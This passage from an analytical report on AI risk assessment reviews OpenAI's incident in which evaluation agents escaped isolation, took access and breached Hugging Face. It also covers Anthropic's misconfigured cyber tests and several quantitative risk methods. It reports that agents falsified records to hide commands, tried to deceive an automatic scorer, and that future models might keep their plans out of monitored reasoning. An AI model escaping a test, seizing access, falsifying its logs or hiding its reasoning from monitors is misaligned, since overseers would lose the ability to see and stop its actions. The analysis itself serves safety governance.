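The decision of 27 June is harder to blame on the capability estimate. Staff had traced the activity to the right evaluation and knew agents were using a message board, but they let the run continue. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats the lasting lessons as ordinary ones, such as isolating the computers that run untrusted code and protecting login details, and the attacker's speed and autonomy as what was new.

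OpenAI's framework already contained a rule about misaligned models used heavily inside the company, and critics had disputed OpenAI's reading of it since February. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that critics accused OpenAI of skipping the required safeguards for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI answered that the rule applied only if a model could also act alone over long periods. Tyler Johnson, who runs the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, argued in July that the model behind the break-in clearly could. Even when a rule is based on a model's capabilities, somebody at the company has to decide when it applies.

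### What OpenAI stopped and changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether and cut the research systems' outside connections. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still running. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Wider training pauses followed in August. Shutting down a model requires an accurate inventory, which OpenAI seems to have lacked for six days.

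The changes that followed concern both the organisation and the models:

- OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- It is writing clearer rules on which warnings staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.
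- It has put high-risk work behind separate layers of isolation, so that one compromised service does not open a route to the internet.
- It is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

Only the last of these changes alters the model. The others would matter even if the model's scores stayed the same, and the second addresses the failures of May and June most directly. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked whether the changes work.

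### What the outside reviewers could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' work. OpenAI set the dates they would cover, and both sides agreed to exclude the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, though the reviewers reported that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Their review gives some independent support to the account of the agents' behaviour, but almost all the evidence about the company's warnings and decisions comes from OpenAI.

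The reviewers also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, because the records were too long for people to read. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified entries so that they appeared to run one command while running another. The falsified entries the reviewers found were small tests and easy to spot, but a skilful falsification would be hard to find. These problems would be worse with a more capable system.

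METR, which employs Wijk and Cotra, has called for fuller investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would trace misconduct to its causes in training and check whether the developer's fixes address those causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six runs (about one in 23,500), in three incidents, in which Claude models reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment and got into the real systems of three organisations.

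Anthropic had also turned off its usual classifiers and monitoring for these tests, though the models kept their safety training. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, found all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April, so about three months passed before Anthropic noticed it. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed either. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic then temporarily halted training and made organisational changes.

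Both incidents happened partly because the company removed safeguards to get an accurate measurement, trusted the test's isolation, and did not watch closely enough to see it fail. But at OpenAI the agents defeated the isolation, whereas Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude took the real systems for part of the exercise. Paganini reports that the three models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. A test of tendencies might therefore have told the models apart, but it would not have found the accidental internet connection.

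Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry. Meta has since made a similar admission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and AISI has reported an incident with its own test agents. These cases came to light because organisations looked for them and chose to publish, so nobody can estimate from them how common such accidents are.

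### A threshold that depends on use

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends on how heavily people rely on a system and its access to sensitive assets, as well as its abilities. A system meets the threshold only if these together make it plausible that it could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

Whether a model meets the threshold can therefore depend on how an organisation uses it. Suppose a newspaper uses a model to suggest headlines, and an AI company uses the same model to write its training code, review changes and summarise safety tests. The newspaper's copy could do little lasting damage. The AI company's copy could insert a flaw into the next model and leave it out of the safety test summary. A capability evaluation would give both copies the same score, but only the AI company's use might meet the threshold.

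A developer can also cross the threshold without training anything. Giving an existing model permission to change the developer's training code may be enough, even months after the last capability test. The developer can return below the threshold by withdrawing the permission, but it would then lose the work the model was doing.

Anthropic recommends that a developer whose systems meet the threshold make a strong argument that those systems will not carry out such sabotage. It expects the argument to draw on four kinds of evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Two would show that the model cannot commit sabotage unnoticed and has no tendency to deceive or manipulate. The other two would show that the company restricts and reviews what its AI systems can change, and that it monitors those systems. At first, the argument may rely mainly on the model's limited abilities. Anthropic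 warns that systems may later become able to detect and manipulate tests, which would weaken the evidence about the model and make the argument depend more on the company's controls.

This describes the danger better than a capability score alone, but it is harder to apply. Anthropic gives no measure of heavy reliance or extensive access, and outsiders can't see how much a company uses its models internally. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had given the agents very little access, and they did the damage using access they had taken. An assessor who looked only at official permissions would have put the research model well below the threshold. To apply the threshold safely, an assessor needs to ask what access a system could obtain, which again requires testing its abilities.

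### Whether institutions would have time

A defender of model testing can reply that the July harms were contained. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal data and some login details, but found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. On this view, the incident involved systems that institutions can still stop, whereas a catastrophe would involve a system too capable for anyone to stop.

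Luck played some part in containing the July attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running around the start of 12 July, and the researchers do not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. The agents were also trying to deceive an automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers, so the attack did not test whether people could contain a system that was hiding from them.

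However, OpenAI had more than six weeks to act between the first observations in late May and the break-in. Institutions can also become much faster at responding. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and about five and a half hours to begin stopping runs after the alert of 19 July. During those hours, according to Axios, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including login details for its security monitoring tool. Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and expects them to pause a severe case within another 30.

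A response within an hour would be quick enough to interrupt an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about two days. It would be too slow for a system that could do irreversible harm in ten minutes, and would not help against one that never set off an alert. OpenAI's monitors depend heavily on what models write in their chains of thought, and the July agents wrote very openly there about their attempts to cheat. If a later model kept its plans out of its written reasoning, the staff on call might have nothing to respond to. The organisation's defence would then depend on a property of the model, as the defenders of model testing argue.

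They are therefore right that a developer should not count on stopping a far more capable system once it has begun to act. The same could be true of gradual disempowerment, where people slowly lose the power to respond. But that does not mean testing the model would be enough. Someone has to run the test securely, and the July agents escaped from a test. A system able to defeat any defence could do so the first time anyone tested it. The decisions that protect people would have to come earlier, when a company chooses whether to train the system, what to connect it to and who may stop it.

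How much warning a company gets depends on how abruptly its models' abilities grow. If they grow in small steps, each generation will produce incidents like those of May and June while the systems are still weak enough to stop. If they jump, as Barnett and Thiergart fear, the company may have to rely on forecasts from smaller models, and OpenAI's forecast for its own research model was too low. Either way, it would help to know before a run begins whether staff would stop it after a warning like the one of 27 June.

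## Methods for estimating real-world harm and society's ability to absorb it

OpenAI took a little over three weeks to go from a preliminary finding about Astra to a formal Critical rating. A wider assessment would have to describe attackers, defenders and institutions in about the same time, or have the evidence ready before the model exists. Researchers have tried three main methods: estimating the expected loss from an attack step by step, asking panels of experts how likely a catastrophe is, and measuring how well prepared a country or company is.

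### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to turn a model's score on hacking tests into a yearly loss in dollars. Many of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage the risks of AI. They described nine kinds of attack, which range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a leading state stealing secrets, and expressed the risk from each as a product of four factors:

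expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the loss rises to about $101 million, roughly five times as much, although no single change looks dramatic. A capability test mainly helps estimate the third factor, the success rate.

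The method has six steps:

1. Choose attacks that are realistic, already common and likely to change with AI.
2. Divide each attack into the four factors, and divide the chance of success into the stages an attacker has to complete.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help, from police, government, company and news sources.
4. Choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) whose scores could indicate how much a model would help.
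5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model could solve a given benchmark task.
6. Draw many random combinations of values from the experts' ranges, which gives a range of possible losses.

For the second step, Murray and colleagues used a public catalogue from the organisation MITRE that sorts attackers' actions into 14 aims, such as gaining access or moving between machines. An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does, so small improvements across stages compound. If an attack has six stages and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack works 26% of the time. If a model raises the success rate of every stage to 90%, the whole attack works 53% of the time.

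The benchmarks were Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers told each expert the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve. This let them estimate the risk from models that nobody has built yet.

An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), studied only the stage of an attack on a large American company in which criminals create and install malicious software. Seven of the 20 invited experts answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question, and the rest still disagreed widely.

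| Model available to the criminals | Average estimated chance that this stage succeeds | Expected loss, if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% (from an earlier panel of forecasters) | Baseline |
| The best models at the time | 30–35% | 1.2 to 1.4 times the baseline |
| A model that solves the hardest tasks in Cybench | 40–65% | 1.6 to 2.6 times the baseline |

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

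In the full study, people estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attacks. In that scenario, a moderately capable criminal group breaks into a small company through software exposed to the internet, encrypts its files and threatens to publish them. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine took part.

The researchers used a form of Delphi study, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then revise them alone. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert faced 50 questions. Each question required four numbers (a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and the expert's confidence in that range), so each expert gave 200 numbers in each of the two rounds. Such a study takes weeks or months.

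Murray and colleagues could not repeat this for all nine attacks, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists and make the same kind of estimates. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers could compare the two groups' estimates only in the small-company ransomware scenario.

| | Nine human experts | Five simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of success at each stage | Similar spread at every level of AI ability | Within 6% of the human figures on average, and never more than 15% away |
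| Numbers of attackers and attacks, and damage | Wide disagreement, which grew as the AI became more able | Up to 70% below the human figures |
| Rise in total risk | Much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten | Smaller |
| Range of uncertainty | Grew as the AI became more able | Narrower, with no clear pattern |
| Effect of a more able model | Total risk always rose | Total risk sometimes fell |

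The simulated experts did well on probabilities, but their total still differed greatly from the human experts' total because errors compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the simulated experts put the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage each at half the human figure, their total would be an eighth of the human one.

The human estimates may not be more accurate, because nobody knows the true answer. One expert, asked how much AI would raise the baseline, gave a value three times lower than it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The average human estimate of total risk was above the range that contained the middle half of the estimates, because a minority of very high values raised it substantially.

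The simulated experts estimated that the AI of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine attacks, most of all in email fraud by amateurs. The estimated risk fell for the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts judged that AI tools would get in the way of skilled operators, and partly because of how they expressed uncertainty.

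The researchers calculated the average of such a range as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose, with invented figures, that the damage from an attack without AI is most likely $10 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. The average is $23.5 million. A simulated expert estimates that the damage with AI is most likely $12 million, with a range of $8 million to $16 million, so the average is $12 million. The most likely damage has risen by a fifth, but the average has roughly halved because the simulated expert's range leaves out very bad cases.

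Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They validated the study only by comparing simulated experts with nine people on one scenario, and nobody has checked the estimates against later losses. The baselines have some support in real records, but the estimates of AI's effect are based almost entirely on judgement.

The study also covers attackers much better than defenders. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the model, and they leave out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. In the earlier calculation about rare attackers, this would mean making attackers more capable while holding fixed the share of attacks that defences stop. They suggest adding safeguards and new defences later, but the study provides little evidence about how well society would adapt.

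Once the experts have finished, a developer can look up a new model's benchmark score and get an estimate the same day, whereas a laboratory trial of novices takes months. But the experts' estimates don't go beyond the hardest benchmark task. The best models in the study had solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and about six months later Mythos Preview took over a whole simulated company network. Once models solve every task, the researchers need harder benchmarks and a new round of expert estimates.

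### Forecasting an epidemic

Criminals attack companies every day, so researchers have some records to start from. There is no comparable record of engineered epidemics, so researchers ask people to estimate probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, took part in one such study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025). FRI's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes a panel of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records.

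The panel estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table gives the experts' median estimates.

| Assumed situation | Chance in 2028 | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% | 333 |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% | 67 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 |
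| The same, but with safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 250 |

In screening, companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence is dangerous. The panel expected screening and model safeguards together to remove nearly 90% of the rise from 0.3% to 1.25%. On these figures, a developer that assessed only the model would miss most of what determines the risk.

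However, the 0.4% depends on demanding conditions. The safeguards included requiring developers to keep the weights of frontier models private and protecting against jailbreaks, and the panel also assumed that major economies would require screening by law. Strong open-weight models are already in circulation, and the Belfer Center at Harvard University notes that the American rules improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind every private DNA supplier. The panel's estimate is evidence that these measures are worth having, but a developer can't count the reduction until the measures are in place.

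The middle two rows are also hard to reconcile. An AI that enables half of all non-experts to make influenza should be much more worrying than one that scores well on a written test, but the median expert gave the first a slightly lower risk. The two figures are close, and a median from a small panel is imprecise, so the experts may have been unable to tell the situations apart. In the later trial with 153 novices, models that did very well on such tests gave participants little measurable help in the laboratory, which shows how different the two situations are.

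Most of the panel expected AI to match the top team of virologists after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had done so by April 2025. If the 1.5% estimate was sound, forecasters should have raised their expectations for 2028 once o3 met the condition.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked a later panel of 77 forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's, although o3 had already passed the written test and the definition now included economic damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Because the panels were different, the results don't prove that the first one was wrong, but they are a reason to distrust forecasts conditional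 on AI reaching a given score.

The same survey provides the nearest thing to a check on the forecasters, because they also predicted the result of the novice trial.

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Forecasters with strong records | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, although they knew the work best. The groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance, but the result is a reason not to rely only on specialists. When 65 of the forecasters answered again three months later, 26 had lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 had kept it and nine had raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

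Parry and colleagues also asked how a different result would change the forecasts. The median forecast of the risk of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded in the laboratory with AI and 5% without it. An assessor could use these forecasts to convert a trial result into a change in risk, which no capability test can do, but the conversion would still be a matter of opinion.

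A decade without such an epidemic would not settle whose forecast is right, because it is almost equally likely under either one. The chance of ten years without one is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year and 86% if it is 1.5%.

### Breaking the forecast into its parts

A panel's median does not show why its members disagree. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), of GovAI, breaks the risk into numbers that others can dispute separately. He considers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and asks what would happen if AI crossed two thresholds. The first is a randomised trial finding that AI enabled another 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make influenza virus. The second is a panel of experts judging that AI helped produce satisfactory attack plans.

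| | Without this help | With this help |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience (about 150,000) who could make the virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science and technology graduates (about 20 million) who could | 1% | 11% |
| Others (about 200 million) who could | 0.1% | 1% |
| Graduates who would try in a given year, per million able to | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
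| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals from repeated random draws, and the calculation also allows for some attackers being stopped. Expected deaths are an average over many possible years, including nearly all in which nobody dies and a very few in which millions do.

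The table shows which inputs a model test could inform. AI makes the share of graduates able to make the virus 11 times larger and doubles the share of those people who would try, so the number of attempts rises 22-fold. A trial could measure the elevenfold change, but nobody can run a trial of how many people would become terrorists. If AI did not make graduates more willing to try, their attempts would rise only elevenfold.

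Righetti had six experts and five skilled forecasters review the model and supply their own numbers. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, close to his. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 11 filled in the same model. Murray and colleagues similarly worried that their own reviewers might have made different estimates if they had built the baseline themselves. Williams and Righetti also worked together on the FRI study, so the two sets of epidemic estimates are not fully independent.

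Righetti put a simple version of the model online, so anyone can change an assumption and see the effect at once. Gathering evidence for the model takes much longer. A trial that could show whether AI had crossed the first threshold would take most of a year, even if the researchers already had a laboratory and staff.

### Indicators of resilience

Forecasts and risk models mostly treat society's defences as fixed, or as either present or absent. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring them directly, country by country, borrowing a method that governments and researchers already use to judge how well a place would cope with floods, epidemics or infrastructure failures.

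They divide what an assessor should measure into three parts. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy dependence on digital services. Coping capacity covers the means to respond to a shock and recover soon afterwards, such as emergency teams and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that make a shock less likely or less harmful, such as security standards or screening of DNA orders.

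None of these can be observed directly, so the assessor chooses indicators, which are measurable facts that stand in for them. The assessor first works out how a threat could cause harm, then looks for data on the conditions that would help or hinder it. The data can come from official statistics, experts or questionnaires that local officials complete. Some indicators are rough. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, suggest using the number of users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as an indicator of how many cyber security specialists a country has.

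The table applies the framework to cyberattacks on two imaginary countries. The indicators come from Gandhi and colleagues, but the scores are invented. They run from 0 to 10, where 10 is safest.

| Part | Possible indicators | Country A, rich and highly digital | Country B, poorer and less digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services, number and severity of past attacks | 2 | 7 |
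| Coping capacity | Response to incidents, number of specialists, speed of installing fixes | 7 | 3 |
| Adaptive capacity | Security standards, training of new specialists, protection of critical infrastructure | 8 | 3 |
| Overall, equal weights | | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Overall, vulnerability counts for half | | 4.75 | 5.0 |

Country A is safer if the three parts have equal weights, but country B is safer if vulnerability counts for half of the total. Neither weighting is obviously wrong, because nobody has the data on past AI-related shocks that would show how much each part matters. A government would learn more from the three separate scores than from the total, because they suggest that A should make sure hospitals can work without their computers and that B should install fixes faster.

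Gandhi and colleagues have tried the method on one real country, Australia, using public data. They did not calculate an overall score. They had no agreed standard of adequate resilience and no comparable results from other countries, so they could not tell whether Australia's performance was good enough. The data were often out of date, and no cyber security index published useful detail. They still made specific recommendations, including larger medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and more cyber security staff.

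Nobody has shown that countries with better scores suffer less harm. Researchers could partly test this with ordinary cyberattacks, by checking whether one year's indicators predict how long hospitals are out of action the next year. They have too few cases to do the same for biological attacks. The framework also leaves out loss of control, because Gandhi and colleagues thought it was not yet defined clearly enough for an assessor to measure society's capacity to deal with it.

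In one respect, the method suits a fast release cycle better than the other two, because hospitals and power grids change more slowly than AI models. An assessor can measure them once a year and have the results ready when a model is released. The researchers suggest developers could then set stronger safeguards in less prepared countries, for example by making the model refuse more requests.

The problem with that suggestion is that the victim of an attack is often in a different country from the user. If a developer relaxes its safeguards in well-defended country A, a criminal there can use the model to attack country B. A pathogen released in one country can also spread to others. For catastrophic misuse, the developer would have to set its safeguards for the least prepared country an attacker could reach, and the user's own country would matter much less.

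### Scoring the companies that deploy AI

A country-level score treats companies as part of the background, although their decisions also affect how exposed people are. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) therefore reverse the framework and ask how a company that deploys AI agents makes society more or less resilient, whether or not it trains the models itself.

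A company increases vulnerability when its agents spread widely and become part of services that people can't do without. It increases coping capacity when it gives customers tools to notice failures and support in dealing with them. Publishing information about failures, testing for new ones and limiting use in critical areas increase adaptive capacity, as do tools that favour defenders, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws.

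Simons and colleagues tried their indicators on Microsoft's public documents. This takes little effort, and other researchers can check the results, but it measures only what a company publishes. A company that promised to watch its agents closely might score well even if its staff left an evaluation running after a warning, as OpenAI's did on 27 June. To validate the indicators, researchers would have to compare a company's score with what happened in its next incident, which requires records that companies rarely release.

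Companies could also use the idea to shift responsibility. Simons and colleagues warn that "resilience" can become an empty slogan, or a way to tell everyone else to adjust to a technology as though it were inevitable. Scoring a company's own contribution partly guards against this, provided the assessor counts the reach of its products as a source of vulnerability. Otherwise a company could earn a good score by selling tools that protect people from problems its other products caused.

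### Whether a false number is worse than none

These methods can produce figures that look far more certain than they are. One view is that a cautious capability threshold is better than a precise estimate that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor object to probability estimates of AI catastrophe for similar reasons, although they also oppose relying on model tests.

Research on terrorism gives the objection some support. Righetti describes a long dispute over whether numerical risk assessment is suitable for terrorism, and cites analysts who used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached very different conclusions. In a 2005 survey, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Neither an attack nor five years without one could have shown that this estimate was wrong.

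A numerical estimate is also easy to manipulate. The estimate for the small-company ransomware scenario is the product of ten factors. If a developer that wanted to release a model put each factor 20% lower, a reviewer might find every change reasonable, but the expected loss would fall by 89%. A threshold leaves less room for this because the developer asks whether its model could give novices meaningful help, and adds safeguards if it can't rule that out, without guessing how many terrorists there are.

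The threshold also depends on a guess about how many people would attempt an attack, though nobody has written it down. In Righetti's model, crossing the two thresholds raises the yearly risk from 0.15% to 1.0%. If ten times as many people were willing to attack, those figures would be roughly 1.5% and 10%, and the thresholds would be dangerously lax. If a tenth as many were willing, the risk after crossing them would be 0.1%, lower than his estimate for a world without AI's help. Anyone who calls for stronger safeguards once the share of graduates able to make the virus rises from 1% to 11% is therefore assuming something about how many of them would try and how police and hospitals would respond.

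Murray and colleagues add that a threshold does not show whether the safeguards it triggers are enough. A developer may know that its model has High capability and that its filters stop most dangerous requests, and still not know whether the remaining risk is one in a thousand or one in ten. They respond to the charge of false precision by arguing that published figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people can argue indefinitely over the word "meaningful", but if one thinks 0.03 graduates per million would attempt an attack and the other thinks 0.3, they at least know what to investigate.

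They also point out that the nuclear and aviation industries moved from qualitative to numerical assessment over decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that emerging practice in AI safety often departs from established risk management, which considers both how likely a harm is and how severe. But the comparison with nuclear power is limited, because engineers can count how often a valve fails, whereas an attacker can study the safety report and choose another method.

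The objection is right about using such a figure to justify a release, and the reply is right that a threshold also rests on assumptions. A developer could keep the threshold as the trigger and publish a risk model beside it. The developer could use the estimate to add safeguards but not to remove them, at least until somebody had tested the most important inputs. This would sometimes delay a harmless model, but if the harm is irreversible, that is probably a smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous model because the product of ten uncertain numbers was small.

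Even under a one-way rule, a developer has to compare the same point in the ranges estimated with and without AI's help. The upper end of Righetti's estimate without AI's help is 1.4% a year, which is higher than his central estimate with it, so a developer that compared those two figures could conclude that AI made the world safer. The developer should choose the point before it knows which models the choice would allow.

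## What company policies and laws require beyond model tests

A developer that let a risk model add safeguards but never remove them would be following a rule it had set for itself. Several company policies and laws already require developers to examine attackers, staff and defences as well as the AI model. Their effect depends on who has to act when somebody finds a problem in any of these areas, and whether that person can stop or change a release.

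### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its released models, and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research clearly exceed those it has already analysed. For each threat model, Anthropic must present its evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, describe its safeguards and how well they work, and assess the absolute risk that remains. It must also explain why the benefits justify the overall risk, and list any ways its practice departed from what the previous report described.

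These reports cover part of the human interaction layer, because a full account of the safeguards has to include who can use a model and who monitors those users. They do not have to include evidence about hospitals, software makers or governments. Anthropic does promise some systemic work on novel biological weapons. It will identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, write recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers. But its release decisions do not depend on whether policymakers act on the recommendations.

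The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after those two have approved it. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only if the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and is too heavily redacted for a reader to judge its conclusions. The trust can ask for a review in other cases. A formal reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly unredacted version of the report, and publishes any disagreements, but can't block a release.

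### What the August report found about people

Anthropic's second Risk Report appeared on 14 August 2026 and covers the period up to 15 July. It includes numerical guesses about attackers, which capability tests cannot provide. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) says that Anthropic estimated three probabilities for a well-funded actor who might design a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic put the high end of the total risk at 1 in 50 per decade and cited estimates as low as 1 in 20,000.

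| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one actor makes the attempt | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident | 5% | 20% |
| All three multiplied together, for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| The same for ten actors | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

thezvi asks how many actors Anthropic has in mind. Multiplying out its figures suggests about ten, because that number gives both ends of its range. With 30 actors the high figure would be about 6% per decade. thezvi also thinks the chance of an attempt is too low, given the historical record of large states, and that it would rise if success became likely.

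None of the three probabilities measures how well a country would contain an outbreak. A country that could vaccinate everyone within a month would have the same three probabilities as one with no vaccine factories. The report's main threat models omit cyber attacks. thezvi understands the argument that these attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but finds the omission odd.

The most consequential finding about people concerned Anthropic's contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both the biological classifiers and the logging on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people had access without these safeguards and held some 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors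 had vetted them, and Anthropic admits that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat models.

Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Staff read the 62 that came neither from Anthropic's own teams nor from deliberate red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Neither a capability test nor an ordinary test of the classifiers could have found this gap, because the fault was in which accounts the classifiers covered. In February Anthropic had rated the risk very low without considering these platforms. The discovery led it to raise its rating of the risk at that time to low.

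Accidents during cyber evaluations at AI companies also led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. Its section on misalignment covers how the company monitors internal use, reviews code and isolates tests, as well as evidence about the models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and made the change to reflect uncertainty. Anthropic also asked an instance of Claude with access to internal documents to review the draft, and Claude reported that senior staff had disagreed about the change.

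Neither new rating seems to have delayed or restricted a model, which is the main weakness of the reports as a way of widening assessment. Anthropic found, corrected and published real problems outside the model, but no rule requires a different decision when the rating is "low" instead of "very low".

A company can also make a finding about people count for less by rewriting its threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August Anthropic accepted that its models might already give relevant actors significant uplift, but judged that they did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to follow the threat more closely, and the new threshold may well do so. But a trial that found large uplift among experts, which would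 have been strong evidence that a model had crossed the old threshold, is much weaker evidence that it has crossed the new one.

### What outside reviewers could change

METR has reviewed parts of both reports. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the February claim that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. This is a criticism of the argument, and the risk could still have been very low.

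In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August version of that section. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but removed nothing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sums up METR's view as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk is low.

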